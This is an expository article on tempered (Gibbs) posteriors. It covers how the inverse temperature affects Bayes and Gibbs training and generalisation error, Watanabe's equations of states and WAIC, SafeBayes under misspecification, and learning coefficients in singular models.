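# The inverse temperature in Gibbs posteriors: its effect on training and generalisation error, and choosing it by minimising WAIC

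## The tempered posterior and the errors it is judged by

A tempered posterior, or Gibbs posterior, is a probability distribution over the parameters of a statistical model. It differs from the posterior of ordinary Bayesian inference by a single number. In ordinary Bayes, a statistician starts from a prior distribution over the parameters, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability density that the model, at given parameter values, assigns to the observed data) and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power β before the multiplication. For independent observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$, a model $p(x\mid w)$ with parameter $w$, and a prior $\varphi(w)$, the tempered posterior is

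$$p_\beta(w\mid X^n)=\frac{1}{Z_n(\beta)}\,\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid w)^{\beta},$$

where $Z_n(\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability one.

The power β is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics. In statistical mechanics, a state of energy $H$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$, where β is the reciprocal of the temperature. Sumio Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) shows that the formula above has the same form, with minus the log likelihood in place of the energy. A large β (low temperature) concentrates the distribution on the lowest-energy states, which here are the parameters that fit the data best, while a small β spreads it out. Ordinary Bayes is the case β = 1, but the formula makes sense for any positive β, and the choice affects both how closely a model fits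 the data in hand and how well it predicts new data.

### A normal mean at several temperatures

Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and a known variance of 1, and the prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ². As a function of μ, the log likelihood is $-\tfrac{n}{2}(\bar x-\mu)^2$ plus a constant, where $\bar x$ is the sample mean. Multiplying it by β turns $n$ into $\beta n$ and has no other effect on the posterior, which is normal with

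$$\text{mean}=\frac{\beta n\,\bar x}{\beta n+1/\tau^2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{\beta n+1/\tau^2}.$$

These are the textbook formulas for a sample of βn observations whose mean is $\bar x$. Take $n=20$, $\bar x=1$ and $\tau^2=1$. At β = 1 the posterior has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.22. At β = 0.1 the twenty observations count as two, and the posterior moves back towards the prior, with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.58. At β = 10 they count as two hundred, and the posterior has mean 0.995 and standard deviation 0.07. The posterior tends to the prior as β → 0 and concentrates at $\bar x$, the maximum likelihood estimate, as β → ∞.

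The extra 180 observations at β = 10 are fictitious. The sample mean is still computed from twenty real ones, so it typically misses the true mean by about 0.22, roughly three times the standard deviation of the cold posterior. That posterior is therefore overconfident about μ. Whether it also predicts badly depends partly on how one turns a posterior into a prediction.

### Predictions, losses and errors

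Bayes prediction uses the average of the model's densities over the tempered posterior, $\mathbb{E}_w[p(x\mid w)]$, as the predictive density. Gibbs prediction draws one parameter from the tempered posterior and predicts with that parameter's density; its score is averaged over such draws. In the normal example, Bayes prediction uses a normal density with variance 1 plus the posterior variance, so it is wider than any density in the model. Gibbs prediction uses a normal density with variance 1, centred at the drawn mean.

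We score the predictive density by its loss, which is the average of minus its log. The training loss takes this average over the training data, and the generalisation loss takes it over a new observation $X$ from the same source.

| | Training loss | Generalisation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $-\frac1n\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_w[p(X_i\mid w)]$ | $-\mathbb{E}_X\big[\log\mathbb{E}_w[p(X\mid w)]\big]$ |
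| Gibbs | $-\mathbb{E}_w\big[\frac1n\sum_i\log p(X_i\mid w)\big]$ | $-\mathbb{E}_w\,\mathbb{E}_X[\log p(X\mid w)]$ |

In either column, the Bayes loss is never larger than the Gibbs loss, by Jensen's inequality, because minus the logarithm is convex. A statistician can compute the training losses from the data but has to estimate the generalisation losses, because they involve an average over the unknown distribution that generated the data.

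An error is a loss minus the loss of $p_0$, the best density in the model. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) subtracts $L_0=-\mathbb{E}_X[\log p_0(X)]$ from a generalisation loss and $L_n=-\frac1n\sum_i\log p_0(X_i)$ from a training loss. Watanabe's earlier *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (preprint 2007, journal 2010) subtracts the corresponding losses of the true density instead. The two definitions agree when the model contains the true density.

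The subtraction removes a good deal of noise. An online tutorial, *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model*, fits a mixture of two normal densities to 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, at β = 1. The Bayes training loss was 1.331 and the loss on 20,000 fresh draws was 1.424. Most of this gap is due to sampling variation rather than overfitting. Even the true density has a training loss that varies by about 0.07 from one set of 100 draws to the next, while the theoretical generalisation error of this model is near 0.005. Neither $L_0$ nor $L_n$ depends on β, so on a given dataset the same β minimises both the loss and the error.

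A training error can be negative. The density $p_0$ is the best one on average over everything the source might produce, and on $n$ particular points some other density will usually fit better. For the normal mean, with true value $\mu_0$,

$$\frac1n\sum_i (X_i-\bar x)^2=\frac1n\sum_i (X_i-\mu_0)^2-(\bar x-\mu_0)^2 .$$

At β = ∞, predicting with the sample mean therefore gives a training error of $-\tfrac12(\bar x-\mu_0)^2$ and a generalisation error of $+\tfrac12(\bar x-\mu_0)^2$. Averaged over datasets, these errors are $-1/(2n)$ and $+1/(2n)$. Fitting the accidental features of the sample lowers the training loss and raises the loss on new data by the same amount.

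The Gibbs generalisation error is never negative, because no parameter can do better than the best one. The Bayes generalisation error is also nonnegative when the model contains the distribution that generated the data. If the model is misspecified, meaning it does not contain that distribution, the Bayes error can be negative, because an average of the model's densities may lie outside the model and be closer to the true distribution than any single density in it.

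### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if exactly one parameter $w_0$ minimises the expected loss $L(w)=-\mathbb{E}_X[\log p(X\mid w)]$ and the Hessian of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there. For large $n$ the tempered posterior is then approximately normal, and Watanabe gives its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) as $\beta n$ times the Hessian. So $\beta$ rescales the sample size in every regular model, as it does for the normal mean.

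Every other model is singular. Neural networks and mixtures are the standard examples, and models with layers or hidden variables are singular in general. A model with two parameters is enough to show what goes wrong:

$$y=abx+\text{noise},$$

with standard normal noise and an input $x$ whose mean square is 1. Only the product $ab$ affects the density, so doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes nothing. Da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, describe the matrix form of the same symmetry in low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product adjusts a large neural network: one factor can absorb an invertible matrix and the other its inverse, and the product stays as it was.

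Now let the truth be zero, so that $y$ is pure noise. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2b^2,$$

which is zero wherever $a=0$ or $b=0$. The best parameters form a cross made of the two axes. At a point $(a,0)$ on one arm, the Hessian has diagonal entries 0 and $a^2$ and zeros elsewhere, so the loss is flat along the arm and curved across it. At the centre of the cross every entry is zero, and no quadratic function approximates the loss at all. The normal approximation to the posterior fails with it.

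The likelihood depends on the data through the least-squares slope $\hat c$. In the cold limit, as β grows, the posterior contracts onto the whole curve $ab=\hat c$ rather than a single point. Every parameter on that curve gives the same density, so the predictions still converge to those of maximum likelihood. In some other singular models, no maximum likelihood estimate exists. Watanabe gives the example of fitting $a\sin(bx)$ with unbounded $b$ when the true function is zero.

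Whether a model is regular can depend on the true distribution. The mixture in the tutorial has two parameters, the weight of the second component and its mean. If the data are standard normal, the best parameter values form a cross like the one above, because the second component can have either no weight or the same mean as the first. If the data are an even mix of two normals with means 0 and 0.3, exactly one pair of values fits, so the case is formally regular. But when the true values lie near a cross, the posterior behaves as if they were on it until the sample is very large. A companion page, *Regular and Singular Models*, shows this with figures reproduced from Watanabe's textbook, which plot posteriors for twelve datasets at a time. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the posteriors are already compact blobs around the true values at $n=50$. For the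 even mix, they are still long ridges at $n=1000$, with a different shape for each dataset.

In a singular model the number of parameters, $d$, is a poor guide to how much the data have to pin down. The quantity that takes its place is the learning coefficient λ, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold. It measures how fast the prior mass near the best parameters shrinks as the meaning of "near" tightens. Let $V(t)$ be the prior probability of the parameters whose expected loss is within $t$ of the minimum. Then, for small $t$,

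$$V(t)\approx c\,t^{\lambda}(-\log t)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, the multiplicity.

For comparison, a regular model with two parameters is $y=ax_1+bx_2+\text{noise}$, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The true parameters are again zero, so the excess loss is $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$. Under a uniform prior on the square $[-1,1]^2$, the regular model has $V(t)=\pi t/2$ for small $t$, which is the share of the square inside a small disc. The product model has $V(t)=\delta(1+\log(1/\delta))$ with $\delta=\sqrt{2t}$, which is the share of the square close to the cross.

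| Tolerance $t$ | Prior mass, regular model | Prior mass, product model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0079 | 0.33 |
| 0.00005 | 0.000079 | 0.056 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.00000079 | 0.0079 |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance divides the regular model's mass by 100, so λ = 1. It divides the product model's mass by about 6, then about 7, and the factor slowly approaches 10, the square root of 100, so λ = 1/2. The approach is slow because the product model has $m=2$, which adds a logarithmic factor to the mass. By this measure, the product model's two parameters count as one parameter in a regular model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter whose excess loss is half as large.

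In a regular model, λ is $d/2$ as long as the prior is positive at the best parameter. Watanabe notes that λ is smaller than $d/2$ if the prior is positive at a best parameter where the Hessian is degenerate. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is zero at the singular points, which raises λ to $d/2$ or more. So λ depends on the model, the truth and the prior, but not on β.

### Names and conventions

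Watanabe's definition raises only the likelihood to the power β, as does recent work on his theory, such as *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025). Much of the literature on Bayesian neural networks raises the prior to the power β as well. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) also temper both in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, but note that other researchers temper only the likelihood.

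In the normal example, raising a normal prior with variance τ² to the power β gives a normal prior with variance τ²/β. With both factors tempered, the posterior mean is $n\bar x/(n+1/\tau^2)$ at every temperature, which is 0.95 for the twenty observations above, and only the width changes. The cold limit is the peak of the ordinary posterior instead of the maximum likelihood estimate, and the warm limit is a flat spread instead of the prior. A result under one convention therefore carries over to the other only after a change of prior.

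The names also vary. In generalised Bayes, a branch of statistics concerned largely with misspecified models, β is often called the "learning rate". Elsewhere it is called the "power", and the distribution a "power posterior". Papers on neural networks usually use the temperature $T=1/\beta$, so a "cold posterior" has $T<1$ and β > 1. Some authors use "temperature" for β itself, which swaps hot and cold. Readers can check an author's scale by finding the end that leads to maximum likelihood, which is the cold end when $T=1/\beta$.

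### Watanabe's remark

The 2007 preprint also proposed WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, which estimates the Bayes generalisation loss by adding a correction for the posterior's spread to the Bayes training loss. Watanabe defined it for every β and called β = 1 the most important case because conventional Bayes estimation uses it. At the end of the section, Watanabe adds that in applications β can be treated as a hyperparameter, a setting the user chooses rather than infers from the posterior, and that "it can be optimized by the minimization of WAIC".

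The paper does not develop the idea further. Its experiment uses reduced rank regression, the product model with matrices in place of $a$ and $b$, and 25 training sets of 500 points each, all at β = 1. Watanabe returned to the general case in the 2010 paper on cross-validation and gave four reasons for studying it. Three are technical: derivatives with respect to β yield useful identities, β = ∞ formally gives maximum likelihood, and sampling algorithms often vary β as they run. The fourth is that β acts as a noise level in regression, so one might reasonably tune it.

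The theory shows that, for large $n$, WAIC and the Bayes generalisation loss have nearly the same average over datasets at any β fixed in advance. Choosing β by WAIC also requires that the β with the lowest WAIC on the user's single dataset give a low generalisation loss.

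## Why an inverse temperature of one is ordinary Bayes

Tuning β means giving up β = 1, which Watanabe equates with "strict Bayes estimation". Three separate arguments support that value. It makes the posterior a conditional probability, keeps predictions consistent from one observation to the next, and gives the lowest expected loss on average over the prior. None of these arguments implies that β = 1 has the lowest generalisation error on a particular problem.

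### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem starts from a joint density for the parameter and the data, $\varphi(w)\prod_i p(X_i\mid w)$, and divides it by the density of the data alone,

$$Z_n(1)=\int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid w)\,dw .$$

At $\beta = 1$, the normalising constant of the posterior is the marginal likelihood. At any other $\beta$, the product $\varphi(w)\prod_i p(X_i\mid w)^\beta$ is generally not a joint density, because $p(x\mid w)^\beta$ does not integrate to one over $x$.

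Suppose a coin is tossed once, and let $w$ be the probability of heads, with a uniform prior on $[0,1]$. If the toss gives heads, the normalising constant is $Z_1(\beta)=\int_0^1 w^\beta dw=1/(1+\beta)$, and tails gives the same value. The two constants add up to 1 at β = 1, 1.33 at β = 0.5 and 0.67 at β = 2, so they are the probabilities of the two outcomes only at β = 1.

Ng and colleagues rewrite a tempered posterior as the ordinary posterior of a different model by dividing $p(x\mid w)^\beta$ by its integral over $x$, which makes it a density again. To compensate, the prior must be multiplied by that integral once for each observation. For the coin, the new prior therefore contains the factor $(w^\beta+(1-w)^\beta)^n$, which changes with the number of tosses $n$.

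### The chain rule and the error λ/n

The free energy is $F_n(\beta)=-\log Z_n(\beta)$. A new observation $X_{n+1}$ multiplies the integrand of $Z_n(\beta)$ by $p(X_{n+1}\mid w)^\beta$, so

$$F_{n+1}(\beta)-F_n(\beta)=-\log \mathbb{E}_w\big[p(X_{n+1}\mid w)^\beta\big],$$

where the average is over the tempered posterior from the first $n$ observations. At β = 1 the right-hand side is the loss of Bayes prediction on the new observation. The free energy is then the total loss of someone who predicts every observation from the ones before it. This is the chain rule of probability, written in logarithms.

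Grünwald and van Ommen note in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) that the chain rule fails for Bayes prediction when β ≠ 1. In the coin example, predicting two tosses together means averaging $w^2$ over the uniform prior, which gives two heads a probability of 1/3. Predicting one toss at a time gives the first head a probability of 1/2. The tempered posterior after that head has a density proportional to $w^\beta$, so the second head has a probability of $(1+\beta)/(2+\beta)$. The product of these two probabilities matches the joint prediction of 1/3 at β = 1, but it is 3/8 at β = 2 and 3/10 at β = 0.5.

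The chain rule also yields the generalisation error at β = 1, once the growth of the free energy is known. Write $K(w)$ for the excess of the expected loss over its minimum $L_0$, and replace the average loss on the data by its expectation. Then

$$Z_n(\beta)\approx e^{-n\beta L_0}\int e^{-n\beta K(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The exponential inside the integral is close to 1 where $K(w)$ is well below $1/(n\beta)$ and negligible where it is far above. The integral is therefore roughly the prior mass within $1/(n\beta)$ of the minimum. By the definition of the learning coefficient, that mass is of order $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ at fixed β. Taking minus the logarithm gives

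$$\mathbb{E}[F_n(\beta)]= n\beta L_0+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

Sampling noise does not change the logarithmic terms. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the corresponding theorem at β = 1 for regular and singular models. The remainder in this theorem converges to a random variable as $n$ grows.

Now set β = 1 and subtract the leading terms at $n$ from those at $n+1$:

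$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Bayes generalisation loss}]\approx L_0+\lambda\big[\log(n+1)-\log n\big]\approx L_0+\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

The expected Bayes generalisation error is λ/n to leading order, which is $d/(2n)$ in a regular model. Deriving this by subtraction assumes that the neglected terms change by much less than $1/n$ when one observation is added. A boundedness result alone does not guarantee this, but the general formula that Ng and colleagues quote from Watanabe's theory also gives λ/n at β = 1.

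For the normal mean with a flat prior, the Bayes generalisation error, averaged over datasets, is exactly $\tfrac12[\log(n+1)-\log n]$. At $n=20$ this is 0.0244, compared with 0.025 for predicting with the sample mean. In singular models, the leading term $\lambda/n$ can take longer to dominate. The product model $y=abx+\text{noise}$ has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, so the $\log\log n$ term reduces the error by about $1/(n\log n)$. At $n=1000$ this correction is still 29% of $\lambda/n$.

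When β ≠ 1, the free energy increment divided by β only bounds the Bayes loss. By Jensen's inequality, it is an upper bound when β < 1 and a lower bound when β > 1. Its average is $L_0+\lambda/(n\beta)$, whereas the exact Bayes loss also depends on the singular fluctuation.

Ordinary Bayes has a further guarantee that does not require a correct model. Averaged over all sample sizes up to $n$, the expected loss of Bayes prediction at β = 1 exceeds $L_0$ by at most a small amount. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), the published version of the SafeBayes paper, traces this result to Andrew Barron in 1998. In their regression problem, the amount is of order $(\log n)/n$. The bound follows from the chain rule, because the losses add up to the free energy.

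### Aitchison's theorem

If the true parameter comes from the prior, and the data and a new observation $X$ then come from the model at that parameter, the predictive density with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes predictive density at β = 1. This result is usually credited to Aitchison's 1975 paper, *Goodness of Prediction Fit*.

The proof is short. Given the data $X^n$, Bayes' theorem says that the parameter follows the ordinary posterior. The new observation therefore has density $\bar p(x)=\mathbb{E}_w[p(x\mid w)]$, with the average taken at β = 1. Let $q$ be any other predictive density, which may depend on the data in any way. Its expected loss given the data exceeds that of $\bar p$ by

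$$\int \bar p(x)\log\frac{\bar p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\bar p$ to $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree. The inequality holds for each dataset, so it also holds on average, even when β is chosen from the data. Therefore no rule for choosing β, including minimising WAIC, can beat β = 1 on this average.

Because the average is over truths as well as datasets, another β may do better at a given truth. The table gives the generalisation error of Bayes prediction, averaged over datasets, for the normal mean with $n=20$ and a standard normal prior.

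| True mean | Error at β = 1 | Best fixed β | Error at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0222 | about 0.3 | 0.0203 |
| 3 | 0.0319 | about 6 | 0.0247 |
| Drawn from the prior | 0.0233 | 1 | 0.0233 |

The model is correct in every row. A warmer posterior does better when the truth lies at the centre of the prior, because it stays closer to the prior, and a colder posterior does better when the truth lies three standard deviations out, because it gives the misleading prior less weight.

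A wrong prior has the same effect on a larger scale. Grünwald and van Ommen fitted a 50-input linear regression whose model was correct, and were surprised to find that posteriors with β below 1 predicted better than ordinary Bayes. When they instead drew the true coefficients from the prior, ordinary Bayes did at least as well on average as any alternative, as the theorem implies. Posteriors with β below 1 predicted better when the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. If the model is misspecified, no parameter generates the data, so the theorem's premise fails. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) cite Aitchison for the claim that traditional Bayesian analysis is optimal only if the model is well specified.

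### β as a learning rate

A tempered posterior also solves an optimisation problem, in which no value of β stands out. For any distribution ρ over the parameters,

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(X_i\mid w)\Big]+D(\rho\,\|\,\varphi)=D(\rho\,\|\,p_\beta)+F_n(\beta),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $p_\beta$ is the tempered posterior. To check this, write out $D(\rho\,\|\,p_\beta)$ using the definition of $p_\beta$. The free energy does not depend on ρ, and the divergence on the right is smallest, at zero, when ρ is the tempered posterior. So the tempered posterior minimises β times the expected total training loss plus the divergence from the prior.

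Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2016), take a decision-theoretic view of updating, known as generalised Bayes. It allows any loss in place of minus the log likelihood, such as the squared error of a prediction. Ordinary Bayes is then a special case, and β is a learning rate. For a general loss, β has to be free because the scale of the loss is arbitrary. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared error by 10,000, so β has to be divided by 10,000 to leave the posterior unchanged.

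Ng and colleagues describe several proposed ways to set the learning rate. Some match the information gained from the data to a target, and others adjust the width of the posterior until its intervals contain the right value as often as they should. Ng and colleagues also argue that tempering is consistent with the Bayesian principle, because tempered posteriors are special cases of generalised Bayes. This is a fair defence of the update rule, but the chain rule and Aitchison's theorem concern prediction, and both still require β = 1.

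### SafeBayes: the case for β below 1

Peter Grünwald's argument for warmer posteriors starts from a different goal. As data accumulate, the posterior should concentrate on the parameter whose density $p_0$ is the best in the model. Proofs that it does so typically assume that

$$\mathbb{E}_X\left[\left(\frac{p(X\mid w)}{p_0(X)}\right)^{\beta}\right]\le 1\quad\text{for every } w.$$

If the model is correct, $p_0$ is the density of $X$, so at β = 1 it cancels and the expectation is $\int p(x\mid w)\,dx=1$. If the model is misspecified, $p_0$ does not cancel and the expectation can exceed 1. In many such cases, the expectation is still at most 1 for every β up to some critical value below 1.

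Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate the condition with a toy model containing only two densities for a coin, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, so 0.8 is the better density. For the worse one, the expectation is $0.6\cdot4^{-\beta}+0.4\cdot4^{\beta}$, which equals 1.75 at β = 1 and is at most 1 only when β is below about 0.29. Suppose 50 tosses give 24 heads and 26 tails. With equal prior weights, the ordinary posterior gives odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the worse density, while at β = 0.29 the odds are about 2.2 to 1. Tails outnumber heads in about 6% of samples of this size. With more data, either posterior would concentrate on the better density, but in a model with very many densities, some bad one is much more likely to fit the sample best by chance.

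The 2017 paper explains why the inequality is enough. Let $q(x)$ be the true density, and consider the functions

$$q(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid w)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Under the inequality, each of these densities integrates to at most 1. Assigning any missing probability to an outcome that never happens makes them a proper statistical model. This model is correct, because at the best parameter the ratio is 1 and the density is $q$. In its ordinary posterior the factors $q(X_i)$ and $p_0(X_i)$ cancel, which leaves the tempered posterior of the original model. A sufficiently warm posterior is thus an ordinary posterior under a correct model, so the standard concentration theorems apply to it. However, the guaranteed rate worsens from $(\log n)/n$ to $(\log n)/(n\beta)$.

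Misspecification is the more serious concern, but the ordinary posterior can fail even when the model is correct. Barron constructed an example, and some concentration proofs that work for every β < 1 need extra assumptions at β = 1. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) argues that such failures need a contrived prior that encodes precise knowledge of the unknown truth, so they give a practitioner little reason to lower β.

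The critical β depends on the unknown truth, so SafeBayes estimates a suitable value from the data. For each β on a grid, it goes through the observations in order, forms the tempered posterior from the first $i-1$ and records the Gibbs loss on the $i$-th. It then picks the β with the lowest total loss. Gibbs loss is essential here because Bayes loss can be low even when every parameter with substantial posterior mass is bad. Expected Gibbs loss cannot fall below $L_0$, and it comes close only if most of the posterior mass is on parameters that are individually good.

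Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment produces that situation. Each observation has up to 50 inputs and one output $y$. Half of the observations, chosen by coin toss, are "easy" points at which all inputs and the output are zero. In the other half, the inputs are independent standard normals, and $y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus normal noise with variance 1/20. The model is a linear regression that averages over the number of inputs used, from 0 to 50. It contains the true regression function and is wrong only in assuming the same noise variance everywhere. Its best density has variance 1/40.

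At β = 1 the posterior moved towards models with many irrelevant inputs. Until about $n=100$, the squared error of its predictions was roughly three times that of the best density in the model. The posterior needed much more data to recover with 100 possible inputs than with 50. SafeBayes consistently chose β below 1 and found the right number of inputs quickly. It needed about twice as many observations as in a comparison experiment with a correct model, as one would expect when half of the data carry little information. In the comparison experiment, ordinary Bayes did very well and SafeBayes slightly worse.

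The authors call their misspecified set-up "evilly chosen", and they do not prove that the failure would persist for ever with unlimited inputs. A smaller failure still occurs when the easy points have some scatter. They also cite a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who found the same pattern in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution data.

### Concentration and prediction

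In the same experiment, ordinary Bayes predicted well by its own standard, the log loss. In the plotted run, its cumulative loss was lower than that of the best density in the model until about $n=100$. Near $n=90$ the lead was so large that, had the data come from the model and prior, a lead that size would have had probability below $e^{-30}$. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. A version with polynomial inputs shows how it happens. The averaged density was very narrow at the easy points, which no single density in the model can match without being too narrow elsewhere. The improvement in log loss at those points outweighed the penalty for a badly wrong regression curve at the others. A low log loss goes with a low squared error for single densities in the model, but not for averages of them.

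Ng and colleagues base their reply to SafeBayes on the fact that averaging can help in a misspecified model, so a posterior that concentrates on the best parameter may predict worse than one that does not. The two-density coin is a simple example. When the true probability of heads is 0.6, the density with 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.778. Weighting the two densities 2 to 1 in favour of 0.8 gives exactly the true probability and a loss of 0.673. After 30 heads in 50 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.8 are about a million to one under the ordinary posterior and about 56 to 1 under the posterior at β = 0.29. With more data, both posteriors concentrate on 0.8, which predicts worse than the 2 to 1 mixture.

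When the posterior does concentrate, temperature also has little effect on predictions. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under their concentration conditions, Bayes predictions at all β in a fixed positive range approach those of maximum likelihood as the sample grows.

The 2014 version of the SafeBayes paper concedes that "standard Bayes is just fine" for anyone interested in log loss. SafeBayes is for those who want good parameters, a good regression curve or a reliable estimate of squared error. WAIC estimates the Bayes log loss. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose β by leave-one-out cross-validation on their misspecified data, log loss "behaved terribly" as the criterion, while squared error worked well. Choosing β by minimising WAIC is likely to do badly too, because the Bayes log loss rewards hypercompression.

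## How training and generalisation error depend on the inverse temperature

The chain rule gives the expected Bayes generalisation error at β = 1, which is λ/n to leading order, but it fails at every other β. Watanabe instead analysed the tempered posterior near the best parameters and obtained all four errors at once. For any fixed β, their averages over datasets, multiplied by $n$, approach these values as $n$ grows:

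| | Training error × n | Generalisation error × n |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $\dfrac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}-\nu$ | $\dfrac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu$ |
| Gibbs | $\dfrac{\lambda}{\beta}-\nu$ | $\dfrac{\lambda}{\beta}+\nu$ |

The learning coefficient λ is the same at every β. The other quantity, ν, is the singular fluctuation, which comes from the functional variance $V$. To compute $V$, take the variance of $\log p(X_i\mid w)$ over the tempered posterior for each training point, and add up these variances. The expected value of $V$ approaches a limit as $n$ grows, and ν is that limit times β/2:

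$$\nu(\beta)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[V].$$

In regular models ν is the same at every β, while in singular models it generally varies.

Estimating a normal mean with a flat prior gives an easy check of the table. The posterior is centred at $\bar x$ with variance $1/(\beta n)$. The expected squared difference between a mean drawn from it and the true mean is the sum of this variance and the variance of $\bar x$, which is $1/n$. The Gibbs generalisation error is half that sum, $\tfrac1{2n}(1+1/\beta)$, which matches the table when λ = ν = 1/2. With the same λ and ν, the Bayes training and generalisation errors are $-1/(2n)$ and $+1/(2n)$ at every β, as they are for maximum likelihood.

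At β = 1 the Bayes generalisation error in the table reduces to λ/n, whatever the value of ν. Watanabe tested this case with reduced rank regressions, using 500 training points, 6 × 6 matrices and a true matrix of rank 3. The largest model had 72 parameters, so the regular formula $d/(2n)$ would give an error of 0.072. The theoretical λ/n was 0.034, and the observed average was 0.035. In the three smaller models that contained the truth, the averages were also within about 5% of λ/n.

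### The equations of states

For both kinds of prediction, the generalisation error exceeds the training error by $2\nu/n$ on average. The Gibbs error exceeds the Bayes error by $\nu/(\beta n)$, on the training data and on new data alike. Eliminating ν gives two relations, which Watanabe calls the equations of states in statistical estimation. Writing $B$ and $G$ for Bayes and Gibbs errors, with subscripts $g$ for generalisation and $t$ for training, they are

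$$\mathbb{E}[B_g]-\mathbb{E}[B_t]=2\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[G_t]-\mathbb{E}[B_t]\big)+o(1/n),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[G_g]-\mathbb{E}[G_t]=2\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[G_t]-\mathbb{E}[B_t]\big)+o(1/n),$$

where $o(1/n)$ stands for terms that shrink faster than $1/n$.

The equations contain neither λ nor ν. They also hold for losses, because the average of $L_n$ over datasets is $L_0$. We can therefore estimate each generalisation loss from the two training losses without knowing the true distribution, which is how Watanabe arrived at WAIC.

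Two of the relations behind the table hold on individual datasets as well as on average, up to terms smaller than $1/n$. One is that the difference between the Gibbs and Bayes errors is the same in training and generalisation. The other is

$$G_g+G_t\approx\frac{2\lambda}{\beta n}.$$

The right-hand side is not random, so at a given β, a dataset with an unusually low Gibbs training error has an unusually high Gibbs generalisation error. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* expresses the same fact by writing the two errors with a shared random term that has opposite signs in each.

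The equations of states and the sum of the Gibbs errors together give three relations among four unknown errors. Watanabe suspects there is no fourth general relation, so one of the errors, or equivalently ν, has to be worked out for each problem.

### From the posterior to a limiting density

The proof describes the posterior as it contracts towards the best parameters. Let $f(x,w)=\log\big(p_0(x)/p(x\mid w)\big)$ be the log density ratio. Its expectation over new data is the excess loss $K(w)$, and its average over the training data is $K_n(w)$. The tempered posterior is proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-n\beta K_n(w)}$.

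Parameters far from the best ones, where $K(w)$ is above some small ε, have posterior weight exponentially small in $n$, while the weight near the best parameters shrinks only like $n^{-\lambda}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Watanabe bounds the probability that sampling noise invalidates this comparison, and shows that the distant parameters do not affect any of the four errors at order $1/n$.

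What remains is a neighbourhood of the best parameters. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, describes two obstacles there. One is the crossings in the set of best parameters, near which the regions of small loss are hard to measure. The sampling noise is also awkward. One can write

$$nK_n(w)=nK(w)-\sqrt{nK(w)}\;\times\;\text{(normalised noise)},$$

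but calculating the normalised noise involves dividing by $\sqrt{K(w)}$, which gives 0/0 at a best parameter.

Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities removes both obstacles. It guarantees a change of variables $w=g(u)$, made up of finitely many local pieces, that turns the excess loss into a single product of even powers $u_j^{2k_j}$ of the new coordinates.

In the same variables, the prior times the Jacobian (the factor by which $g$ stretches volume) is a smooth positive function times $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all coordinates and pieces. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum in a single piece.

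For the product model $y=abx+\text{noise}$ with a uniform prior, $K=\tfrac12a^2b^2$ is already a product of powers. Both coordinates have $k=1$ and $h=0$, so λ = 1/2 and $m=2$. The two-input regression is regular, but it still needs a change of variables because its excess loss $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is a sum. Setting $a=u$ and $b=uv$ turns the loss into $\tfrac12u^2(1+v^2)$. The factor $(1+v^2)/2$ is never zero, so rescaling $u$ absorbs it. The Jacobian is $|u|$, so $u$ has $k=1$ and $h=1$, which gives λ = 1.

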